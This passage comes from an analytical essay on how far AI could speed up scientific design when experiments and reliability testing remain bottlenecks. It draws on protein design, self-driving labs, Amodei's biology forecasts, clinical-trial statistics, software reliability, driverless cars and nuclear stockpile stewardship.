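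Drexler recommended designing large, stiff, slow-moving parts with simulations that need little computation. The entrepreneur accepted that engineers can do this, because the forces in such parts are too weak to break bonds. The two sides still disagree about the chemistry needed to make the first such part.

### The argument from proteins

Yudkowsky and Soares think that biology offers a way around that chemistry. Every cell contains ribosomes, which build any protein they receive instructions for. Proteins hold their shape mainly through forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond, but they can make materials stronger than themselves, such as bone and the lignin that stiffens wood. So a designer could use ribosomes to make proteins, the proteins to make better tools, and those tools to build with strong materials. Evolution would not have found this route, because a half-finished manipulator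 arm is useless to a cell.

The chemist Richard Smalley raised the main objection in a 2003 debate with Drexler, and *Grey goo is unlikely* repeats it. To make atoms react in exactly the right way, a builder needs something much like an enzyme, and enzymes work in water and make the kinds of materials found in living things. Those materials include bone and wood, but nobody has shown that enzymes could make diamond. titotal also doubts that a wobbly protein would hold a tool tip better than the precise instruments physicists already use.

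The protein argument makes a good case that such machines are possible, but gives much less reason to think that anyone could design them without testing. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that the problem can be solved mostly by thinking and that the testing would not take very long. The ribosome is not evidence for this guess, because evolution produced it by trial and error.

### Models trained on decades of experiments

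Sceptics long used protein folding as their example of a problem too hard to calculate. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out a protein's shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted protein shapes in an international contest with a typical error of about the width of an atom. Yudkowsky has remarked that those sceptics have been less vocal since.

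People who believe in the bottleneck also cite AlphaFold as evidence, because it relies on existing data rather than solving the Schrödinger equation. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive since 1971. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. These patterns come from evolution, in which many variants arose and those that worked survived, so AlphaFold is less dependable for proteins that have no natural relatives.

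Protein structure prediction supports both sides. DeepMind went on to publish predictions for over 200 million proteins, more than a thousand for each structure in the training data. These predictions depended on the laboratory work, but a designer in 2020 could use fifty years of experiments without waiting fifty years. No such archive exists for diamond surfaces.

Designing a new protein is a harder test, because the designer cannot rely on evolution having produced it. Antibodies are a useful case because they are both medicines and the model for Sandberg's defence against replicators. Companies usually find them by immunising animals or by screening millions of candidates. In 2025 Chai Discovery used its model Chai-2 to design antibodies for 52 targets, and made at most twenty designs for each in the laboratory. About 16 per cent of the designs bound to their target, compared with less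 than 0.1 per cent for earlier computational methods, and half of the targets had at least one design that bound. Later that year another company, Nabla Bio, reported binders for all sixteen targets it had tried, with a few dozen designs for each.

For half of the targets, all twenty of Chai's designs failed. If each design had had an independent 16 per cent chance of binding, that would have happened for only about 3 per cent of targets. So the model did well on some targets and badly on others, and twenty more designs might also fail on a target where the first twenty had failed. Still, one round of twenty tests is a tiny experiment for the field, and defenders who had captured a replicator could run it quickly. Binding is also only the first requirement of a medicine. An antibody can bind its target perfectly and do nothing useful, or cause harm elsewhere, which is why clinical trials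 come afterwards.

Predicting what happens elsewhere requires predicting how whole cells behave, and learned models have done much worse at this. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well seven deep-learning models could predict changes in a cell's gene activity when researchers boosted two genes at once. Several of the models had been trained on data from millions of cells. None was more accurate than a deliberately simple method that added together the measured effects of boosting each gene alone. For genes missing from their training data, none of the models consistently predicted the effect of a change better than a guess based on the average effect of the other genes.

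Later in 2025, a group at Shift Bioscience, a British company, disputed how bad this is. They argued that the usual error measures score guesses close to the average too favorably, and that some deep-learning models beat uninformative guesses on better measures. Even if they are right, a model would have to do much better than an uninformative guess to make an experiment unnecessary.

The difference from AlphaFold is probably in the data. The archive of protein structures gives one fairly definite answer for each protein. A cell's response depends on its type, age and recent history, and the usual way of measuring its gene activity destroys it, so nobody can observe the same cell with and without the change. Coveney and Highfield warn more generally that a learned model may go badly wrong outside the examples it trained on, though it can fill in gaps between them if the pattern there is smooth.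 A replicator that used chemistry unknown to biology would lie outside all the examples we have.

### When a calculation can replace a test

Mathematics requires no experiments. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. A day later there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The result implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

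Nothing in this work had to wait for a material to age or a patient to recover. The definitions contain everything there is to know about the problem, and the check is itself a calculation. With no test rounds in the schedule, the time depends only on thinking and computing, so mathematics is where a very fast designer should pull furthest ahead of people. Engineers can get some of the same advantage if their problem meets four conditions:

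- They know the rules that govern the behaviour in question, or have a model trained on closely similar cases, and can afford to run the calculation.
- They know the starting conditions well enough, including the impurities and whatever else the design will meet.
- Somebody has compared the method with real measurements on similar problems, so that they know how large its errors are, and the design has a margin larger than those errors.
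- They have thought of every way in which the design could fail badly.

An engineer who wants to know whether a furnace will destroy a replicator can meet all four. The strength of chemical bonds is well known, the inside of a furnace is simple, and the engineer can make up for a small error in the calculation by turning up the heat. Offutt preferred this kind of defence. The designer of a shield that must work in soil can perhaps calculate how strongly a detector binds to a known replicator. But to calculate whether it would also bind to something in a beetle, the designer would need a list of the molecules in beetles, and nobody has made one for most species.

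## Running experiments faster and in parallel

To get that list, biologists would have to catch beetles and measure what is in them. When designers need a fact that nobody can calculate, they can still try to get it sooner by shortening each test round or running many tests at once.

### Where the time in a round goes

Someone has to prepare a test, wait for the process under study to run its course, then measure and analyse the result. Some tests also need an authority's permission. The length of a round is therefore

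t = preparation + process + measurement and analysis + approval.

Running an experiment often takes less time than processing its results. According to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, Anthropic argues that an experiment may take three days, while cleaning up, analysing and documenting the results takes several weeks. If that work took 25 days, an AI system that did it in one day would cut the whole round from 28 days to four, and a system that did it instantly would cut it only to three.

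Preparation time can also shrink a great deal. Most laboratory instruments cannot exchange data, so specialists spend weeks or months connecting them. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) reports that the company's new shared specification cuts this to hours or minutes. It also lets AI agents run the instruments around the clock, which gives a laboratory about four times as many working hours as a forty-hour week. Preparation also includes choosing what to make, and specialists have usually needed weeks or months to design a protein that binds to a given target. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, the company's models designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets, and between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs worked. A laboratory still had to make the proteins to find out which ones worked.

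Better measurement can produce more data from experiments without speeding up the reactions themselves. Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University used to let a chemical reaction finish, which could take up to an hour, and then measure the product. In 2025 they described a system that keeps the mixture flowing and changing, and measures it every half second. The new system collected at least ten times as much data in the same period, although the chemicals reacted no faster.

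*Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude cut the time spent on one kind of drug-approval paperwork roughly ninefold. An American company that applies to test a new drug on people still normally has to wait 30 days before starting, and the regulator's standard review after the trials takes about ten months. A legislature could shorten these periods, but it would have to accept less scrutiny or pay for more reviewers.

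Engineers can speed up some processes with heat, because many chemical reactions roughly double in speed for every ten degrees Celsius. A plastic that would turn brittle after ten years at 20°C should then do so after seven and a half months at 60°C. But this works only if the same reaction causes the damage at both temperatures. Living things tolerate less heat. A hen's egg hatches after 21 days at about 37.5°C, and boiling it would kill the embryo. Plant breeders have used light to speed up growth. In 2018 a group in Australia reported growing up to six generations of wheat a year under lamps lit for 22 hours a day, compared with the usual two or three in a greenhouse. That gain is useful but far smaller than a millionfold speedup.

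### A thousand laboratories at once

Suppose a project consists of a thousand experiments that each take a week. The time a thousand laboratories could save by sharing the work depends on how many of the experiments have to wait for an earlier result.

| How the experiments depend on each other | One laboratory | A thousand laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Every experiment is independent | 1,000 weeks | 1 week |
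| A hundred separate chains of ten | 1,000 weeks | 10 weeks |
| One chain of a thousand | 1,000 weeks | 1,000 weeks |

In a single chain, each experiment depends on the result of the one before, so 999 of the thousand laboratories stand idle. They could instead run later experiments in advance, in every version that might be needed. If every result is either yes or no, that means two versions of the second experiment, four of the third, and so on. Covering m steps in one week takes 2^m − 1 experiments, so a thousand laboratories can cover nine steps a week (511 experiments) but not ten (1,023), and the chain takes 112 weeks. A million laboratories could cover nineteen steps a week and finish in 53 weeks, so a thousand times as many laboratories would only cut the time by about half. If each experiment has ten possible results instead of two, a thousand laboratories can cover only three steps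 a week.

Guessing ahead also fails when an experiment needs the physical product of the previous one. For example, a wheat breeder cannot plant the next generation until the current one has produced seed.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project to make a protein more cheaply outside living cells. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots prepared and measured more than 36,000 of them. The protein cost 40 per cent less to make than with the best earlier method. People still loaded the chemicals and improved the procedures, and the project covered only one protein.

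The project tested 36,000 mixtures in six rounds averaging 6,000 each. A chemist testing one mixture a day would need almost a century to test that many. Most of the speedup came from testing in parallel, which suited the problem because each mixture could react in its own small well without affecting the others.

A group at MIT under Ju Li reported similar work in 2025. Their system, CRESt, tried more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 tests in three months to find a better fuel-cell catalyst. The best catalyst, a mixture of eight elements, gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The system used cameras to detect errors, such as a misplaced sample, and suggested corrections. Li called CRESt an assistant to researchers and said it did not replace them.

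Robots can also produce doubtful discoveries quickly. In 2023 the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted, in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and others re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that it had made no new materials. They argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the robots had probably made a known compound with its elements mixed at random, rather than the predicted compound, which had the same elements in a regular order. The two can look almost alike in the A-Lab's X-ray test. The robots had made dozens of powders in under three weeks, but the automatic analysis was too weak to identify them. The A-Lab's leaders accepted that a person could have analysed the samples better, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory can do.

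James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told *Scientific American* that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Zou also warned that these laboratories can be prohibitively expensive, Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

### Amodei's estimate of a century in a decade

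Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, made the best-known attempt to estimate how much all this could speed up medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagines AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work ten to a hundred times faster than people, exist in millions of copies and can direct laboratory equipment. He asks what they would achieve in their first five to ten years.

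Amodei rejects both the view that they would transform the world within days and the view that they would hardly matter. He borrows an idea from economics: an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence gains little once something else is scarce. He names five things that might be:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow when they grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
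- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose among them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He thinks intelligence can loosen most of these over time. For instance, a clever biologist might invent a test on cells that makes an animal experiment unnecessary.

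He bases his number on the history of biological tools. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes that if there were many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. And since most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, researchers could pursue many at once. At ten times the present rate, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

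Amodei's argument depends heavily on whether faster discovery of tools speeds up the whole of biology. If these discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, biology moves 5.5 times as fast, and a century of progress takes 18 years. Amodei avoids this result by assuming that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the tools. His example of CRISPR fits that assumption poorly, because no country approved a treatment until 2023, eleven years after scientists showed how to edit DNA with it.

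He doubts that AI could speed up biology a hundredfold, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what nobody can deduce. He is very sceptical of a century of progress in one year, yet open to a thousand years of it in five to ten, even though the rates are similar. These views are consistent if most of the extra progress happens in parallel. A chain of experiments that takes four years cannot fit into one year, but ten years leave room for it and for thousands of other chains. However, a thousand years of progress probably includes longer chains than a hundred years does, which weakens this explanation.

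### Why trials take so long

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The statistics bear him out. Let d be the size of a drug's benefit divided by the typical spread between patients. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit by the usual standard of proof, a trial needs about

n = 16 ÷ d²

people in each group. If the benefit is a fifth of the spread, n is 400. If it is as large as the spread, n is 16. Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within nine months, and thinks that two would arguably have been enough. He expects about a year per drug for treatments that work really well, with a few attempts at each.

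But a better drug does not reduce the number of people needed to check for rare harm. If none of the n people in a trial suffers a certain side effect, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about 3 in n people. They therefore need about 3,000 patients to rule out a harm that affects one in a thousand. If the harm takes five years to appear, they must also follow those patients for five years.

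### Too cautious or too hopeful

Some readers who expect superintelligence think Amodei stops too soon, because his AI systems begin at about the level of a Nobel Prize winner and he says little about what much better ones could do later in the decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI systems do about as much research as people, the amount they do will grow at least 25-fold a year. Amodei's critics ask how he can be sure that nobody would find a way round each of his bottlenecks with so much thought available. He can't be sure, but the possibility of an undiscovered way round is no reason to expect any particular speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also forecasts about a century of progress in a decade, with slower gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

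Doctors and drug companies have mostly made the opposite objection, and more loudly since Amodei shortened his forecast. In September he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). According to the Chinese news site Sina (2026), he added the condition that people apply AI to every stage of biomedical research. In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's sale of shares, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness could be "relics of the past" in less than ten years.

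EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the 2024 essay's timeline began only when powerful AI arrived, and that the essay set a different goal for each disease. For example, the essay acknowledged that some rare cancers would probably persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that doctors and Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the new timeline impossible. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, called the part about mental illness "absolute fantasy". *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), gave the most specific reason. It said that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip.

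Seven years is an average for today's drugs, and the COVID vaccines took far less. Even at seven years, a drug that entered human testing by 2029 could reach patients by 2036. But that leaves time for only one attempt, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Companies could test many drugs at once. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of working, ten drugs give a 65 per cent chance that at least one will work, and thirty give 96 per cent. But if the drugs all rely on the same mistaken theory, testing thirty is little better than testing one. For about two decades, companies tested one drug after another against amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and nearly all of them failed to slow the disease.

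So the two sides disagree mainly about how many attempts fit into ten years. Researchers could learn from several failures and still finish in time if each trial took one year, but seven-year trials would require them to be right the first time for almost every disease.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, the AI-designed drug that has got furthest in development, gives some idea of how long drug development takes with AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until the patient cannot breathe. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to pick the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. According to the medical news service AJMC, the company had its candidate drug after 18 months and had finished the first tests in people 30 months after it began looking for a target. Companies often need four years or more to reach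 a candidate.

The next stage went more slowly. The trade publication GEN reported that Insilico had launched a Phase 2 study, the first test in patients, in China in April 2023. The first Phase 3 patient took the drug 41 months later, on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole project will then have lasted at least nine years, including a year and a half to find the drug. Finding the drug instantly would have shortened the project by only about a sixth, consistent with Amdahl's law.

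Biology accounts for only part of the delay. In the Phase 2 trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks each. The rest of the 41 months went on work such as finding patients, analysing results and preparing the next trial, much of which AI systems could probably speed up. According to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, Insilico also skipped a round of testing in China, the larger Phase 2 trial that many companies run before Phase 3, which saves time only if the small trial's result was correct.

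The small trial was promising. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that after twelve weeks, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before. According to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*, the placebo group lost 20.3 millilitres. But each dose group had only 18 patients, so a few unusual results could have shifted the average.

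Phase 3 will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks. A shorter trial would need many more patients because the disease destroys lung capacity gradually. After twelve weeks, a drug that slows the loss has had less than a quarter of its one-year effect, but the measurements are just as noisy. By the formula for n, a twelve-week trial would need (52 ÷ 12)² ≈ 19 times as many patients, or about 6,000. That many would be very hard to recruit for a rare disease, and the trial would not detect harm that starts in the sixth month.

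### Quick measurements in place of slow outcomes

Lung capacity is a proxy, a quick or cheap measurement that researchers use instead of the slow outcome that matters. Patients want to live longer, and doctors would need a longer or much larger trial to see whether a treatment helps them do so.

Measuring a good proxy instead of the final outcome can shorten a trial by years. Effective HIV drugs reduce the amount of virus in the blood within weeks, whereas untreated patients may take a decade to develop AIDS. Trials in the 1990s showed that patients whose virus levels fell stayed healthier, and regulators then let companies use virus levels to test new drugs.

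Other proxies have misled doctors. People whose hearts beat irregularly after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs to make the beat regular. A large American trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. In about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The irregular beat was a proxy for the risk of death, but suppressing it did not remove that risk, and the drugs added to it.

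Animals can also serve as proxies for people. On 13 March 2006, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that activates T cells. The German company TeGenero hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The men got 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a five-hundredth of that dose. Within ninety minutes they had headaches, pain and fever as their immune systems released large amounts of signalling molecules. Within a day all six were in intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

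The monkeys had seemed a good choice because the antibody binds to the same receptor in them as in people, and about as tightly. Researchers later found that one group of human T cells that remember past infections and react strongly carries the receptor, while the corresponding monkey cells have lost it. TeGenero had also tested the antibody on human blood cells in a dish and seen no alarming response, but in those tests the antibody floated freely. When British government scientists fixed it to a plastic surface, the cells reacted much as the men's had.

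A permitted experiment could therefore have replaced the harmful one, but nobody knew which one until after the injuries. Better reasoning might also have helped. An official inquiry calculated that the starting dose would occupy about 90 per cent of the receptors, a high level for the first dose of a drug meant to activate immune cells. Regulators now tell companies to start near the smallest dose expected to have any effect.

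The doctors had also given the drug to all six men in little more than an hour. If they had treated one and waited a day, they would have injured only one. Running tests in parallel saves time, but it also multiplies the harm if the tests share a wrong assumption. Safety rules now usually require a wait after the first volunteer, which deliberately adds a round of testing.

Ageing is the hardest case for proxies. Amodei thinks that slowing it may depend above all on a reliable biological marker of age, since otherwise each trial could take decades. He wants a marker that a drug cannot improve unless it also slows ageing. Suppose that one candidate drug in 10,000 slows ageing and improves the marker, while one in 100 improves only the marker. A designer who screens a million candidates will find about 100 drugs that work among some 10,000 that don't. Screening a billion gives the same proportion.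 Faster design makes this problem worse in practice, because designers will rely on the marker for many more decisions before anyone sees whether the drugs slow ageing.

Researchers could find out whether a marker predicts death without a long wait by checking it in blood that earlier studies collected decades ago from people whose later health is on record. But the heart trial showed that a drug can improve such a marker and still kill people, so researchers would have to give people drugs and follow their health for years at least once.

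### More ideas than experiments

By 2026 some scientists had noticed that their testing was falling behind their thinking. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 per cent had a shrinking one. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

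A backlog can grow even when testing speeds up. If a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test them all, and now has twelve and tests eleven, it tests more ideas than before but its backlog grows by one a month. The survey shows that ideas have sped up more than tests for a large minority of scientists. However, it measures opinions, and Peter Hall notes that its online panels may have included too many keen AI users.

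No one knows how good the untested ideas are, either. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google who co-led the study, told Gamble in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that his team had not looked at their quality, though he suspects that many deserve a test. A long queue matters less if AI systems can pick out the best ideas. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that AI can use earlier results to improve the next experiment even when physical work limits the speed of research. However, about half of the scientists in the survey said that AI pushed them towards safer projects.

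Among scientists who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. Gamble observes that in the physical sciences, this check is often the experiment itself. A biologist, for example, has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. Codreanu expects faster progress in fields where ideas can be tested entirely by computer, although these fields can still run short of computing power and good data.

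## Showing that a safety-critical design works

A biologist who makes a predicted protein needs only one good result to learn that it can bind. An aircraft's flight controls or an active shield is harder to check, because a design that works on nearly every occasion can still be unacceptable. Someone has to show that the design will almost never fail, which is a separate task from finding it. A very fast designer might find the design in an afternoon but have no way to speed up the demonstration.

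Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied the second task for computers that control systems such as aircraft and trains. They concluded that even if engineers wrote software reliable enough for an airliner, they would not know it was that reliable until people had used it for a very long time.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a design fails in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent and that p stays the same. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

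(1 − p)^n.

After n successes in a row, a tester can rule out any value of p that would have made such a run very unlikely. By the usual standard, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5 per cent, so the largest value that remains is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

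p ≈ 3/n.

If 600 fire extinguishers all work when tested, the rule of three lets the tester be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 200 is faulty. Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

The rule also works with hours in place of trials:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With a thousand units |
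|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even if a system met this target, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. However fast the designers think, the test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if one occurred.

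### Attempts to shorten the wait

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, examines the known ways of getting the same confidence from less testing. Its target is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than the last row of the table. At that rate, the average time to the first failure would be more than a million years for one computer and 114 years for ten thousand computers running together.

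One idea is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its programmers had fixed one fault and on less than 0.08 per cent after they had fixed six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that testers would wait about 340,000 years to see one. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with thousands of such faults would still fail often, and fixing any one of them would make almost no difference.

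Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version is wrong once in a million inputs, and the errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong. Separate versions help, but nobody can calculate how much without measuring the joint failures, and measuring them takes as long as testing the whole system. Drexler's design diversity has the same weakness, which would be worse if copies of one AI system produced all the designs.

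Testing faster than real time sometimes works. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes 16 months. They thought faster testing was little use for flight controls, which take in about ten readings a second and use most of their computer's capacity. A superintelligent designer might have far more computing power, and on a machine a million times faster, testing three billion hours of flight would take about four months.

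But the simulated flights would have to resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. The tester therefore needs to know, for example, how often ice forms on a sensor while a tired pilot is doing something unusual. With the extra computing, the missing knowledge is about the weather and the crew rather than the software, as Offutt said it would be.

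Lower reliability targets are much easier to demonstrate. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A test team could run 30,000 simulated emergencies, which by the rule of three would support that figure if the software never failed. Other safety mechanisms must then provide the rest of the reliability the plant needs.

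For the highest reliability targets, regulators have mostly checked how engineers wrote the software instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, acknowledges that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. But using a good method is only limited evidence that the software is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For example, if a method has produced eight perfect products in a row, the chance that the next one is perfect is 90%.

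### Offutt's car without a driver

Offutt's example of a design that can be tested only through use was the car, and driverless cars have since tested his claim on a large scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, over which the fleet would kill about 96 people. At the time, Google's whole fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

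Google's project became Waymo, whose cars have now driven about the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's analysis found 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse. An independent study of about 50 million of those miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study*, 2026).

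The difference is much too large to be luck. At 2013 national rates, human drivers would have injured about 200 people over 270 million miles, while Waymo's cars injured fewer than 40. Human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that the cars kill fewer people. Kalra and Paddock were also right that nobody would drive so far before release, since Waymo collected most of its miles by carrying passengers.

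On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. There were no injuries or collisions, but on 11 November California barred the cars from its freeways. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, changed the software and brought the rides back from late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state banned the cars because they kept entering construction zones despite the corrections.

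The 270 million miles could not have ruled this out. A fault that appears only at freeway closures is tested only when a car reaches one, so miles on clear city streets add no evidence about it. Waymo had been taking passengers on Californian freeways for only a year. Its cars are also copies of one another, so three of them could make the same mistake at the same place, which three unconnected human drivers probably would not. The failed correction matters too. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, so the only way to be confident in a repair is to run the repaired system for a long time without trouble. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles may have been driven by versions of the car that are no longer in use.

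Offutt was right that some flaws would appear only in use, but he overestimated how long they would take to appear, at least for a company that gives half a million rides a week and records everything its cars' sensors detect. Every few days, a fleet of that size can encounter the kind of event that a professional driver would encounter once in a career.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear explosions

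The US nuclear stockpile is the clearest case of other evidence largely replacing a forbidden experiment. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests by September 1992. Since then it has had to judge without nuclear tests whether its weapons would work, even as they aged and engineers had to replace parts with slightly different ones.

Under the substitute, which the government calls stockpile stewardship, scientists study the parts of an explosion that they are allowed to reproduce. Each year technicians take apart some warheads of each type and look for corrosion and cracks. In one kind of experiment, physicists replace the plutonium with another heavy metal, set off the ordinary explosives around it and take X-ray pictures of the metal as it collapses. In another, they use real plutonium, deep underground in Nevada, in an arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction. They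 also heat and squeeze tiny capsules with giant lasers to study fusion. Scientists combine the results in supercomputer simulations of the whole explosion. The directors of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether they still trust the weapons.

The laboratories even found a way to speed up the aging of plutonium. Plutonium damages itself as it decays, and nobody knew whether a core would still work after fifty or a hundred years. Researchers mixed in some plutonium-238, which decays much faster, so the metal aged by many years in a single year. In 2006 they concluded that most cores should last at least 85 years.

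All of this depends on the old tests. Physicists check their programs against the records of real explosions, and for a long time they adjusted some numbers in them until the answers matched. They also stay close to designs that once worked. The W52, an army warhead, shows one reason for that caution. During an earlier pause in testing, from 1958 to 1961, engineers gave it a safer explosive and were confident that it would perform as before. When they tested it after the pause, it produced only a small part of the expected yield.

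A simple enough design doesn't need a record of past cases. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima fired one piece of uranium into another, and its designers were so sure of the physics that they never tested a complete one before using it. They did test the plutonium bomb first, because its explosives had to crush a metal ball evenly from all sides. The amount of testing depended on how hard the design was to predict, as Drexler's exploratory engineering would suggest. A furnace for destroying replicators would be easy to predict, like the uranium bomb. A shield operating in a forest would be far harder to predict than either bomb, and its designers would have no records of replicator outbreaks to check their programs against.

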